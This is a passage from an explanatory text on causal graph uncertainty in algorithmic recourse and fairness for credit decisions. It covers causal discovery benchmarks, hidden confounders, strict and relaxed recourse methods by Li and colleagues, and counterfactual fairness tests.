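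*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that compares 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems, giving each method 1,000 records per system. A hundred of the systems imitate everyday processes with named variables, including ten about finance and credit. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1.

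| Method | Computer-generated systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GIES, a version of GES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause, a pretrained neural network | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

PC barely beat a method that puts the variables in a random order, and LiNGAM did worse than random ordering on two of the three groups. The comparison is a little unfair to PC, which leaves some links without a direction and draws far fewer false arrows than the random method. On the everyday processes, PC made about 34 errors per graph and the random method made 93, but 34 is still a lot for true graphs with only 25 to 67 arrows. FoundCause did best, though pretrained networks like it may have been trained on simulations that resemble the test. The rankings also changed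 on real data sets with published graphs.

Real data with a known causal graph are scarce. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists the standard sources, including a network of 11 proteins on which biologists have run experiments, data on gene regulation, and laboratory devices whose variables a computer can set. The source closest to applicant data is a network of 27 variables about car insurance, but its data are simulated. A method's accuracy on proteins or devices is weak evidence of its accuracy on borrowers, whose features interact differently and who may have lied on the form.

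For decision data, researchers sometimes check whether a discovered graph can generate realistic records. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) does this to test fairness methods, and finds that the success of PC and GES varies widely between data sets. The check can expose a bad graph, but passing it doesn't confirm that a graph is right, since the two savings and debt models would pass equally well.

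### Graphs from experts and language models

Most work on recourse, including the German credit and HELOC examples, assumes a graph that seems sensible instead of learning one from data. An expert can use knowledge that is not in the data, for example that borrowing more does not change a person's age. Missing arrows also make an expert's graph partly testable. The German credit graph implies that age and repayment period are unrelated among people with loans of the same size, which an analyst can check.

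Language models can supply similar knowledge. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a model answered questions about standard benchmark networks and was right on 93.3% of those about the direction of a link and 66.4% of those about whether a link exists. The paper compares the model with a simulated expert set to be right 90% and 70% of the time, respectively, so the comparison is not evidence about human experts.

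Even 93.3% accuracy leaves a lot of room for error in a whole graph. If errors are independent, a model with that accuracy gets the direction of all of ten links right only about half the time. At 66.4%, the chance of judging all 21 pairs of seven features correctly is less than one in 5,000. High accuracy in judging whether links exist can also mean little. The car insurance network has 52 links among 351 pairs, so always answering "no link" would be right 85% of the time.

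The benchmark networks have been in the literature for decades, so a language model may have been trained on text about them. A lender's own features are less familiar. The accuracy on directions is still useful, because records can leave the direction of a link undetermined. It makes sense to use the data to determine which links exist, as far as possible, and to ask people or models about the direction of any links the data leave undirected.

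### Hidden common causes

All of this assumes causal sufficiency. Without it, the correlation between savings and debt has a third explanation, in which neither affects the other. Suppose illness, which the lender does not record, lowers savings by 0.75 and raises debt by 0.8 for each unit of severity. The correlation is then −0.75 × 0.8 = −0.6, as before, but changing savings will not affect debt.

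Illness and savings may also both matter. Let F be the hidden factor, with variance 1:

- S := a·F + U_S
- D := b·S + c·F + U_D

The effect of savings on debt is b, and the records show only that b + a·c = −0.6. Since the variance of debt is 1, the product a·c can't be larger in size than 0.8·|a|/√(1 − a²). The square of a is the share of the variation in savings that the hidden factor explains, so a limit on that share gives bounds on b:

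| Largest share of savings that the hidden factor explains | Possible effect of savings on debt |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.6 |
| 5% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| 20% | −1.0 to −0.2 |
| 36% | −1.2 to 0 |
| 50% | −1.4 to 0.2 |

If debt does not affect savings, and the lender is sure that illness and similar factors explain less than a third of the variation in savings, it can at least conclude that saving more reduces debt. The records can't confirm that limit, and without a limit b could be any number. The IDA method would return −0.6 and 0 for these two variables, whatever the true effect.

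When the outcome is a yes or no, some bounds on the effect hold without any limit on the hidden factor. Maathuis and Nandy give an invented example in which 500 of 1,500 prisoners choose to join a rehabilitation programme. After release, the police rearrest 100 of the 500 participants and 500 of the 1,000 others. The programme seems to lower the rearrest rate from 50% to 20%, but perhaps only motivated prisoners joined.

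If everybody had joined, the 100 participants who were rearrested still would have been, but we don't know how many of the other 1,000 people would have been. The rearrest rate would therefore be between 100/1,500 and 1,100/1,500, or 7% and 73%. If nobody had joined, it would be between 33% and 67%. The effect of the programme lies somewhere between a reduction of 60 percentage points and an increase of 40, so a parole board could not tell from these bounds whether the programme helps.

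The best-known discovery method that allows for hidden causes is FCI, an extension of PC that also marks where an unmeasured factor might explain a link. FCI has to choose among many more graphs than PC, and *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* shows that equivalent graphs need not have the same links when hidden causes are allowed.

### Learning from how applicants respond

An experiment can show which graph is right when records can't. A bank could match the savings of a randomly chosen half of its customers, with the money locked in the account. Suppose this raises their savings by 0.5 on average. If savings affect debt, their debt will fall by 0.3 compared with the other half. If debt affects savings instead, their debt will stay the same. With 175 customers in each group, the bank has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Illness can't distort the comparison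 because the bank chooses who gets the money at random.

Decision rules can act as experiments too, since people change their behaviour when a rule changes. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2020 that designing a rule that rewards improvement in turn requires causal inference. If a company could always find a rule that makes applicants better programmers, it could use that ability to find out which features cause programming skill.

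Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod let a decision-maker try a sequence of rules and observe how applicants respond. König and colleagues also cite Bechavod and others (2021) and Harris and others (2022), who use the shifts in the data caused by applicants' responses to find out which features are causes. Harris and others treat the rule as an instrumental variable, like the regional pay law that affected savings only through salaries.

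The hiring company could double the weight of GitHub activity in one of two regions, chosen at random, and tell applicants there. It could then give the same programming test to a random sample of applicants in both regions. If activity rises by 40 contributions a month and test scores stay the same, applicants are gaming the metric. If scores rise by 2 points, each extra monthly contribution seems to raise the score by 0.05 points.

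That average may not match any applicant's actual gain. Suppose four in five applicants run the automatic tool and gain nothing, while one in five writes real software and gains 10 points. The average gain is still 2 points. The experiment measures the effect of whatever applicants chose to do in response to this rule, so the company can't use it to promise a gain to an individual who writes software or to one who installs the tool. To estimate the two effects separately, the company would need to measure the two activities as different variables.

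The method also requires that the rule affects skill only through GitHub activity, and that the same kinds of people apply in both regions. A rule that favours active GitHub users may attract better programmers from elsewhere, and the company would mistake their existing skill for improvement. Lenders face a further difficulty because they see repayment only from the people they accept.

Applicants put in much of the time and effort this learning requires. A few weeks of wasted GitHub contributions may be tolerable, but a degree takes years. To learn by experiment whether a two-year master's degree raises skill by 0.3 standard deviations, a company would need about 175 people to take one, or 350 years of study in total. If the degree taught them nothing, they would have lost that time, and many would be rejected again. König and colleagues warn that unrewarded effort can be a serious burden,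 and they cite research showing that rules designed to resist gaming can also impose burdens.

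## Can one recommendation succeed under every plausible graph?

In the savings and debt example, the lender can't tell from its records which of the two affects the other, so it can't tell what an action would do. Suppose savings S and debt D are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the lender accepts anyone whose S exceeds their D by at least 1.6. An applicant with average savings and average debt has S = 0 and D = 0.

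| Action | Total change | S − D if savings affect debt | S − D if debt affects savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 1 | 1.6, accept | 1, reject |
| D = −1 | 1 | 1, reject | 1.6, accept |
| S = 0.8 and D = −0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6, accept | 1.6, accept |
| S = 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.56, accept | 1.6, accept |

The cheapest action under each graph fails under the other. Two of the actions succeed under both, but they require 60% more change.

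Setting both features works because the decision rule uses no others. If an action sets every feature the rule uses, the decision is the same under any graph, even one where illness causes both features and neither affects the other. Raising savings alone to 1.6 is less safe because it relies on extra savings not increasing debt. If a hidden factor explained half the variation in savings, each unit of savings might add 0.2 to debt. The applicant would then have S − D = 1.28, and the lender would refuse.

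The disadvantage is that the calculation leaves out side effects that help the applicant. If savings affect debt, saving 0.8 more lowers debt by 0.48, so the applicant has to pay off only another 0.32. The real effort is then 1.12 instead of 1.6. It is also 1.12 if debt affects savings.

An applicant who can check their progress doesn't have to choose in advance. They can raise their savings by 1 and see what happens to their debt. If it falls by 0.6, they apply; otherwise, they pay off 0.6 first. This plan costs 1 or 1.6, depending on which graph is right, if nothing else changes in the meantime.

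Applicants often can't set every feature a rule uses, because rules may include age or past defaults. The analyst then has to look for an action that works under many graphs.

### Every graph, or most of them

Li and colleagues, whose mortgage example this is, proposed two methods for this in November 2026. Both start from a given set of candidate graphs, normally a Markov equivalence class. They fit Gaussian-process equations to each graph. An action passes under a graph if it meets the safety margin from Karimi and colleagues' 2020 method, with γ = 2. The two methods differ in how many graphs it has to pass under:

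- Strict method (*Worst-Case Recourse*): minimise cost(a), subject to the action a passing under every candidate graph
- Relaxed method (*Graph-Weighted Recourse*): minimise cost(a), subject to the action a passing under graphs with a total weight of at least 1 − ε

The weights add up to 1, and Li and colleagues make them equal if they have no reason to prefer a graph. With 20 equally weighted graphs and a required weight of 80%, an action has to pass under at least 16. With few graphs, the requirement changes in big steps. For savings and debt, a required weight of 50% allows S = 1, and any higher requirement is equivalent to the strict method.

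The relaxed method counts the graphs under which an action passes. It doesn't average the predicted results, because a big success under one graph could then hide a failure under another. For example, the average effect of savings on debt over the two graphs is −0.3. Using that figure, an analyst would advise the applicant to raise savings to 1.23, which is more than the 1 needed if savings affect debt and still fails if debt affects savings.

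Li and colleagues tested the averaging rule on simulated models with three variables and six candidate graphs, using the exact equations. Averaging the scores produced an action for 99% of applicants, but only 4% of those actions worked. Requiring an action to succeed under graphs holding 80% of the weight produced one for 94% of applicants, and 84% of those actions worked.

To find an action, the search goes through each set of features that the applicant may change:

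- Start from several values: no change, the middle of the allowed range, and a random point.
- Calculate a loss, which is the cost of the action plus a penalty if a smoothed measure of success is too low. In the strict method this measure depends mostly on the worst graph, and in the relaxed method it is a weighted average.
- Move the values a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat.
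- At every step, draw new predictions under each graph and apply the real pass-or-fail test. Keep the cheapest action that passes.

The search needs the smoothing because a plain pass or fail gives it no direction to move in. If nothing passes, the applicant gets no recommendation.

### When no action works under every graph

Suppose the lender looks only at debt and the applicant can change only savings. If savings affect debt, saving more can lead to acceptance. If instead debt affects savings, no amount of saving changes debt, so the lender still refuses. No action therefore works under both graphs.

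Li and colleagues prove this more generally. Let X_i be the only feature the applicant can change, and suppose the equivalence class leaves the direction of the link between X_i and X_j open. Then at least one candidate graph contains the arrow X_j → X_i. Suppose the rule uses only features that, in this graph, are neither X_i nor its descendants, such as X_j alone. An action on X_i changes only X_i and its descendants, so the score stays the same. The lender refuses again, and the strict method has no solution, even if an action would succeed under a graph with the opposite arrow.

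A larger example shows how the requirement becomes harder to meet as the analyst adds graphs. A central variable X1 is linked to 19 others, each equal to 0.6·X1 plus noise. There are 20 equivalent graphs, and in one of them X1 affects all 19 others. In each of the remaining graphs, one of the 19 affects X1, and X1 affects the other 18.

The applicant can raise X1 by up to 3. The decision rule adds up six outer variables with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and −2, which sum to 1, and doesn't use X1 itself. If all arrows start at X1, raising it by θ raises the score by 0.6θ. If one outer variable with weight w affects X1 instead, that variable doesn't respond, and the score rises by only 0.6 × (1 − w) × θ, which is zero when w is 1.

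Li and colleagues consider 100 applicants who need increases between 0.25 and 1.5, evenly spaced.

| Required share of graphs | Graphs that must pass | Largest increase an applicant can be sure of under them | Applicants served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 1.8 | 100 |
| 80% | 16 | 1.44 | 95 |
| 90% | 18 | 0.72 | 38 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the model that generated the data, all arrows start at X1, so raising X1 would have worked for all 100 applicants. The strict method would have given none of them a recommendation. Li and colleagues designed the rule to produce this result, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

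### How often the advice worked

Li and colleagues tested both methods with equations estimated from only 128 records. In each setting, they drew 100 rejected applicants from each of ten simulated populations, and the candidate graphs always included the true one. The relaxed method required an action to succeed under graphs holding 80% of the weight. For comparison, they picked one candidate graph at random for each applicant and searched for an action under that graph alone.

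| Setting | Strict: returned, worked | Relaxed: returned, worked | One random graph: returned, worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, 6 graphs | 906, 896 | 925, 882 | 945, 557 |
| Chain of 10 variables, 10 graphs | 548, 507 | 688, 349 | 683, 367 |
| Chain of 20 variables, 20 graphs | 341, 251 | 436, 184 | 433, 181 |

With three variables, both methods were far better than relying on one graph. On the 20-variable chain, the relaxed method had higher coverage than the strict one, but only 42% of its actions worked, compared with 74% for the strict method. The relaxed method's advice failed for 252 people and the strict method's for 90. For applicants served by both methods, the relaxed method's actions required about 23% less effort.

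All 436 of the relaxed method's actions passed a final check with new draws from the fitted models, compared with 229 of the strict method's 341. An analyst who relied on this check would have chosen the relaxed method, even though its advice worked less often.

This is because each of the 20 equivalent graphs of the chain starts at a different variable, and applicants could change only the two variables at the ends. An end variable affects others only if it is the starting variable. So in at least 18 of the 20 graphs, changing the ends has no side effects, and the predicted result is the same, with no uncertainty. The relaxed method needs only 16 graphs, which made the check easy to pass. In this test it therefore did the same as methods that treat features as independent.

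In the true graph, the chain starts at the first variable, so changing that variable has side effects. The simulated effect on the next variable was equally likely to be positive or negative. When it was negative, the side effects probably cancelled part of the gain. This would explain why the relaxed method's success rate varied so much across the ten populations, averaging 43% with a standard deviation of 49 points. In most of them, the advice must have worked for nearly everyone or almost no one.

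When Li and colleagues gave the strict method the exact equations, all its actions worked, as they must if the true graph is among the candidates. Its 90 failures on the chain of 20 therefore come instead from estimating the equations from few records and from the search itself. The search keeps the action that takes the least effort among those that pass a noisy test, which favours actions that pass by luck.

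### The loan applicants

The second test used the seven-feature loan model from the 2020 experiments by Karimi and colleagues. One set of candidates had four equivalent graphs, which disagreed on the direction between education and income and between loan amount and repayment period. A larger set of eight also disagreed on the direction between income and savings. Each action raised a single feature, and the relaxed method required half the weight.

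| Can applicants change savings directly? | Candidate graphs | Strict: returned, worked | Relaxed: returned, worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 937, 925 | 937, 909 |
| Yes | 8 | 922, 921 | 933, 922 |
| No | 4 | 200, 186 | 225, 191 |
| No | 8 | 19, 17 | 202, 186 |

When applicants could add to their savings directly, uncertainty about the graph hardly mattered. In the true model, savings affect no other feature, so adding to them gives the same result under all four graphs. In a graph where savings affect income, that side effect helps the applicant.

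Without that option, many applicants probably had to rely on a higher income also raising their savings, an effect missing from four of the eight graphs. The relaxed method could ignore those four, and it served 202 people. When Li and colleagues raised the required weight from 50% to 60%, so that five graphs had to pass, it served only 31.

The four additional graphs are not equivalent to the true one, so a lender with enough records could rule them out. Leaving them in reduced the number of people the strict method served from 200 to 19. Because a single graph can block every action under the strict method, removing implausible graphs before the search is worthwhile.

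The low numbers also reflect the limited choice of actions. A larger loan makes repayment less likely in this model, but applicants could only increase features. They could not borrow less, as the 32-year-old in the German data was advised to do.

### What the weights mean

The weights express how much importance the analyst gives to each graph. Li and colleagues say that they are not calibrated probabilities, so a required weight of 80% does not mean an 80% chance of success. Equal weights are not neutral. On the chain, 18 graphs have the same implication for the applicant, so equal weighting gives that implication 90% of the weight, although the records don't support it any better than the alternatives.

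Li and colleagues tested the effect of unequal weights on 500 rejected applicants, using chains of 20 variables in which applicants could change three interior variables. The required weight was 80%.

| Weights | Actions returned | Actions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 205 | 162 |
| 80% on the true graph | 236 | 236 |
| 80% on a wrong, over-optimistic graph | 258 | 38 |

If one graph gets 80% of the weight, an action has to succeed only under that graph. The test deliberately gave that weight to the wrong graph that most exaggerated what a low-effort action would achieve, so it shows how much harm misleading weights can do. Coverage would not reveal the problem, because the worst weights produced the most recommendations.

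Good weights for the graphs are hard to get from records. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the graph search on resampled records and counting how often each graph appears, as Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. This measures how much the result depends on which people are in the records. It doesn't help with savings and debt, because every resample would produce the same undirected link, and listing both graphs each time would give each a weight of one half.

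Another way is to assign prior probabilities to the graphs and update them with the data. *CAFE* (2026) trains a neural network to make predictions averaged over the graphs, weighted by their updated probabilities. But where equivalent graphs give different predictions, the average still depends on the prior, however many records there are.

If relationships are nonlinear and noise is additive, as the fitted Gaussian-process equations allow, the data can often distinguish graphs in the same equivalence class. An analyst who believes these assumptions could give more weight to graphs whose equations fit better. Li and colleagues weight the graphs equally, but they note that equations with additive noise may fit some of them badly.

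The applicant may also know something that the lender doesn't. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the weight an action achieves and the graphs under which it fails. For example, the lender could tell the mortgage applicant, "Saving more will be enough unless your debt payments are keeping you from saving," and most people know whether that applies to them.

### Limits of the candidate set

Even the strict method protects applicants only against the graphs the analyst has listed. Li and colleagues take the equivalence class as given and assume no hidden common causes. If a discovery algorithm removes a real link, or if illness affects both savings and debt, the true graph won't be among the candidates. The strict method may then still work for the applicant who sets both savings and debt, but not for one who can change only two of 20 features.

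Both methods also have to fit and check every graph. This took about four seconds per applicant for the chain of 20 variables, which has only 20 graphs, but a class of densely linked graphs can contain millions.

The search can miss an action that works under every graph, so an applicant who gets no recommendation may still have one available. In the tests with three variables and exact equations, such an action existed for 950 of 1,000 applicants, and the strict method found none for 33 of them. Half of the actions it did find required at least 20% more effort than necessary. On the chain of 20 variables, it found an action for every applicant who had one.

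### Fairness when the graph is uncertain

Uncertainty about the graph also affects tests for discrimination, because these tests depend on which features a protected attribute such as sex or race affects. A rule is *counterfactually fair* if each person would have received the same prediction had their protected attribute been different and their noise terms stayed the same.

A rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to select such features when the analyst knows only the graph's equivalence class. Like setting every feature in the mortgage example, this doesn't require knowing the exact graph, but it also has a drawback. In one set of simulations in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues,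 2020), restricting a classifier to non-descendants reduced its accuracy from about 90% to 67%.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that fair predictions don't guarantee fair advice. Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose income is above average, and two groups have the same average income, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2. The lender accepts half of each group, but rejected people need an average raise of 0.8 in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call recourse individually fair if its cost would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. A rule that uses only non-descendants of group membership achieves this, provided that the possible actions and their costs don't depend on the group. Their definition assumes one known SCM, so the same rule could be fair under one candidate graph and unfair under another.

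*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses a method similar to the strict one to train fair rules. Its criterion, *interventional fairness*, requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same whatever value an intervention gives to the protected attribute, with any features that the rule may legitimately use held fixed, such as strength for a physically demanding job. Estimating these distributions requires adjusting for the right set of variables, and several sets are possible when some arrows in the graph are uncertain. The method computes the unfairness with each set and penalises the largest value during training.

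Chikahara groups the variables into clusters and learns a graph of only the clusters, which reduces the number of independence tests. On the German credit data, the resulting model had an unfairness of 0.065, compared with 0.173 for a model without a penalty. The two models ranked customers almost equally well. However, Chikahara had to assume a particular graph to measure unfairness on real data.

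The worst case over plausible graphs is easier to handle in fair prediction than in recourse. A lender that gives everyone the same score is fair under every graph, so a fair rule always exists, and the lender only has to determine how much accuracy it must give up. An applicant has no such fallback, and there may be no action that works under every graph.

Li and colleagues also list *CausalGuard* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as a fairness method, but it estimates the effects of treatments. It uses a language model to rate which arrows are likely, removes some with independence tests, and weights the remaining graphs by how well they fit the data. It then averages the estimated effects and calculates an interval around the average. The interval is guaranteed to contain the weighted estimate for a new person at least 90% of the time, even if all the graphs are wrong, but it isn't guaranteed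 to contain the true effect. For savings and debt, both graphs fit equally well, so the weights would depend on which arrows the language model rated likely.

Valério and colleagues check existing rules instead of training new ones. They run a discovery algorithm on resampled records, list all the graphs it finds, and fit a linear SCM to each. For every graph, they calculate how many people would get a different prediction if their protected attribute changed, then report the average and a 95% interval across graphs.

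They tried this on simulated data with a protected attribute A and two features, X1 and X2. Among people who got a negative prediction from a logistic regression, the table gives the share who would have got a positive one if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| What the analyst assumes | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 0% to 60% |
| A comes before X1 and X2 | 58% | 50% to 67% |
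| A has no direct effect on X1 | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

Both assumptions narrow the interval, but around opposite conclusions. A narrow interval therefore shows that the remaining graphs agree, perhaps because the analyst has excluded the ones that don't.

For the Florida court records, they assumed that no other feature affects race, age or sex, and that these three do not affect one another. Among white defendants whom a logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, about 27% (interval 25% to 29%) would have got the opposite prediction had they been Black, even though the model did not use race as an input. The estimate comes from 352 graphs, none of which allows for a hidden common cause, such as a neighbourhood where the police make more arrests.
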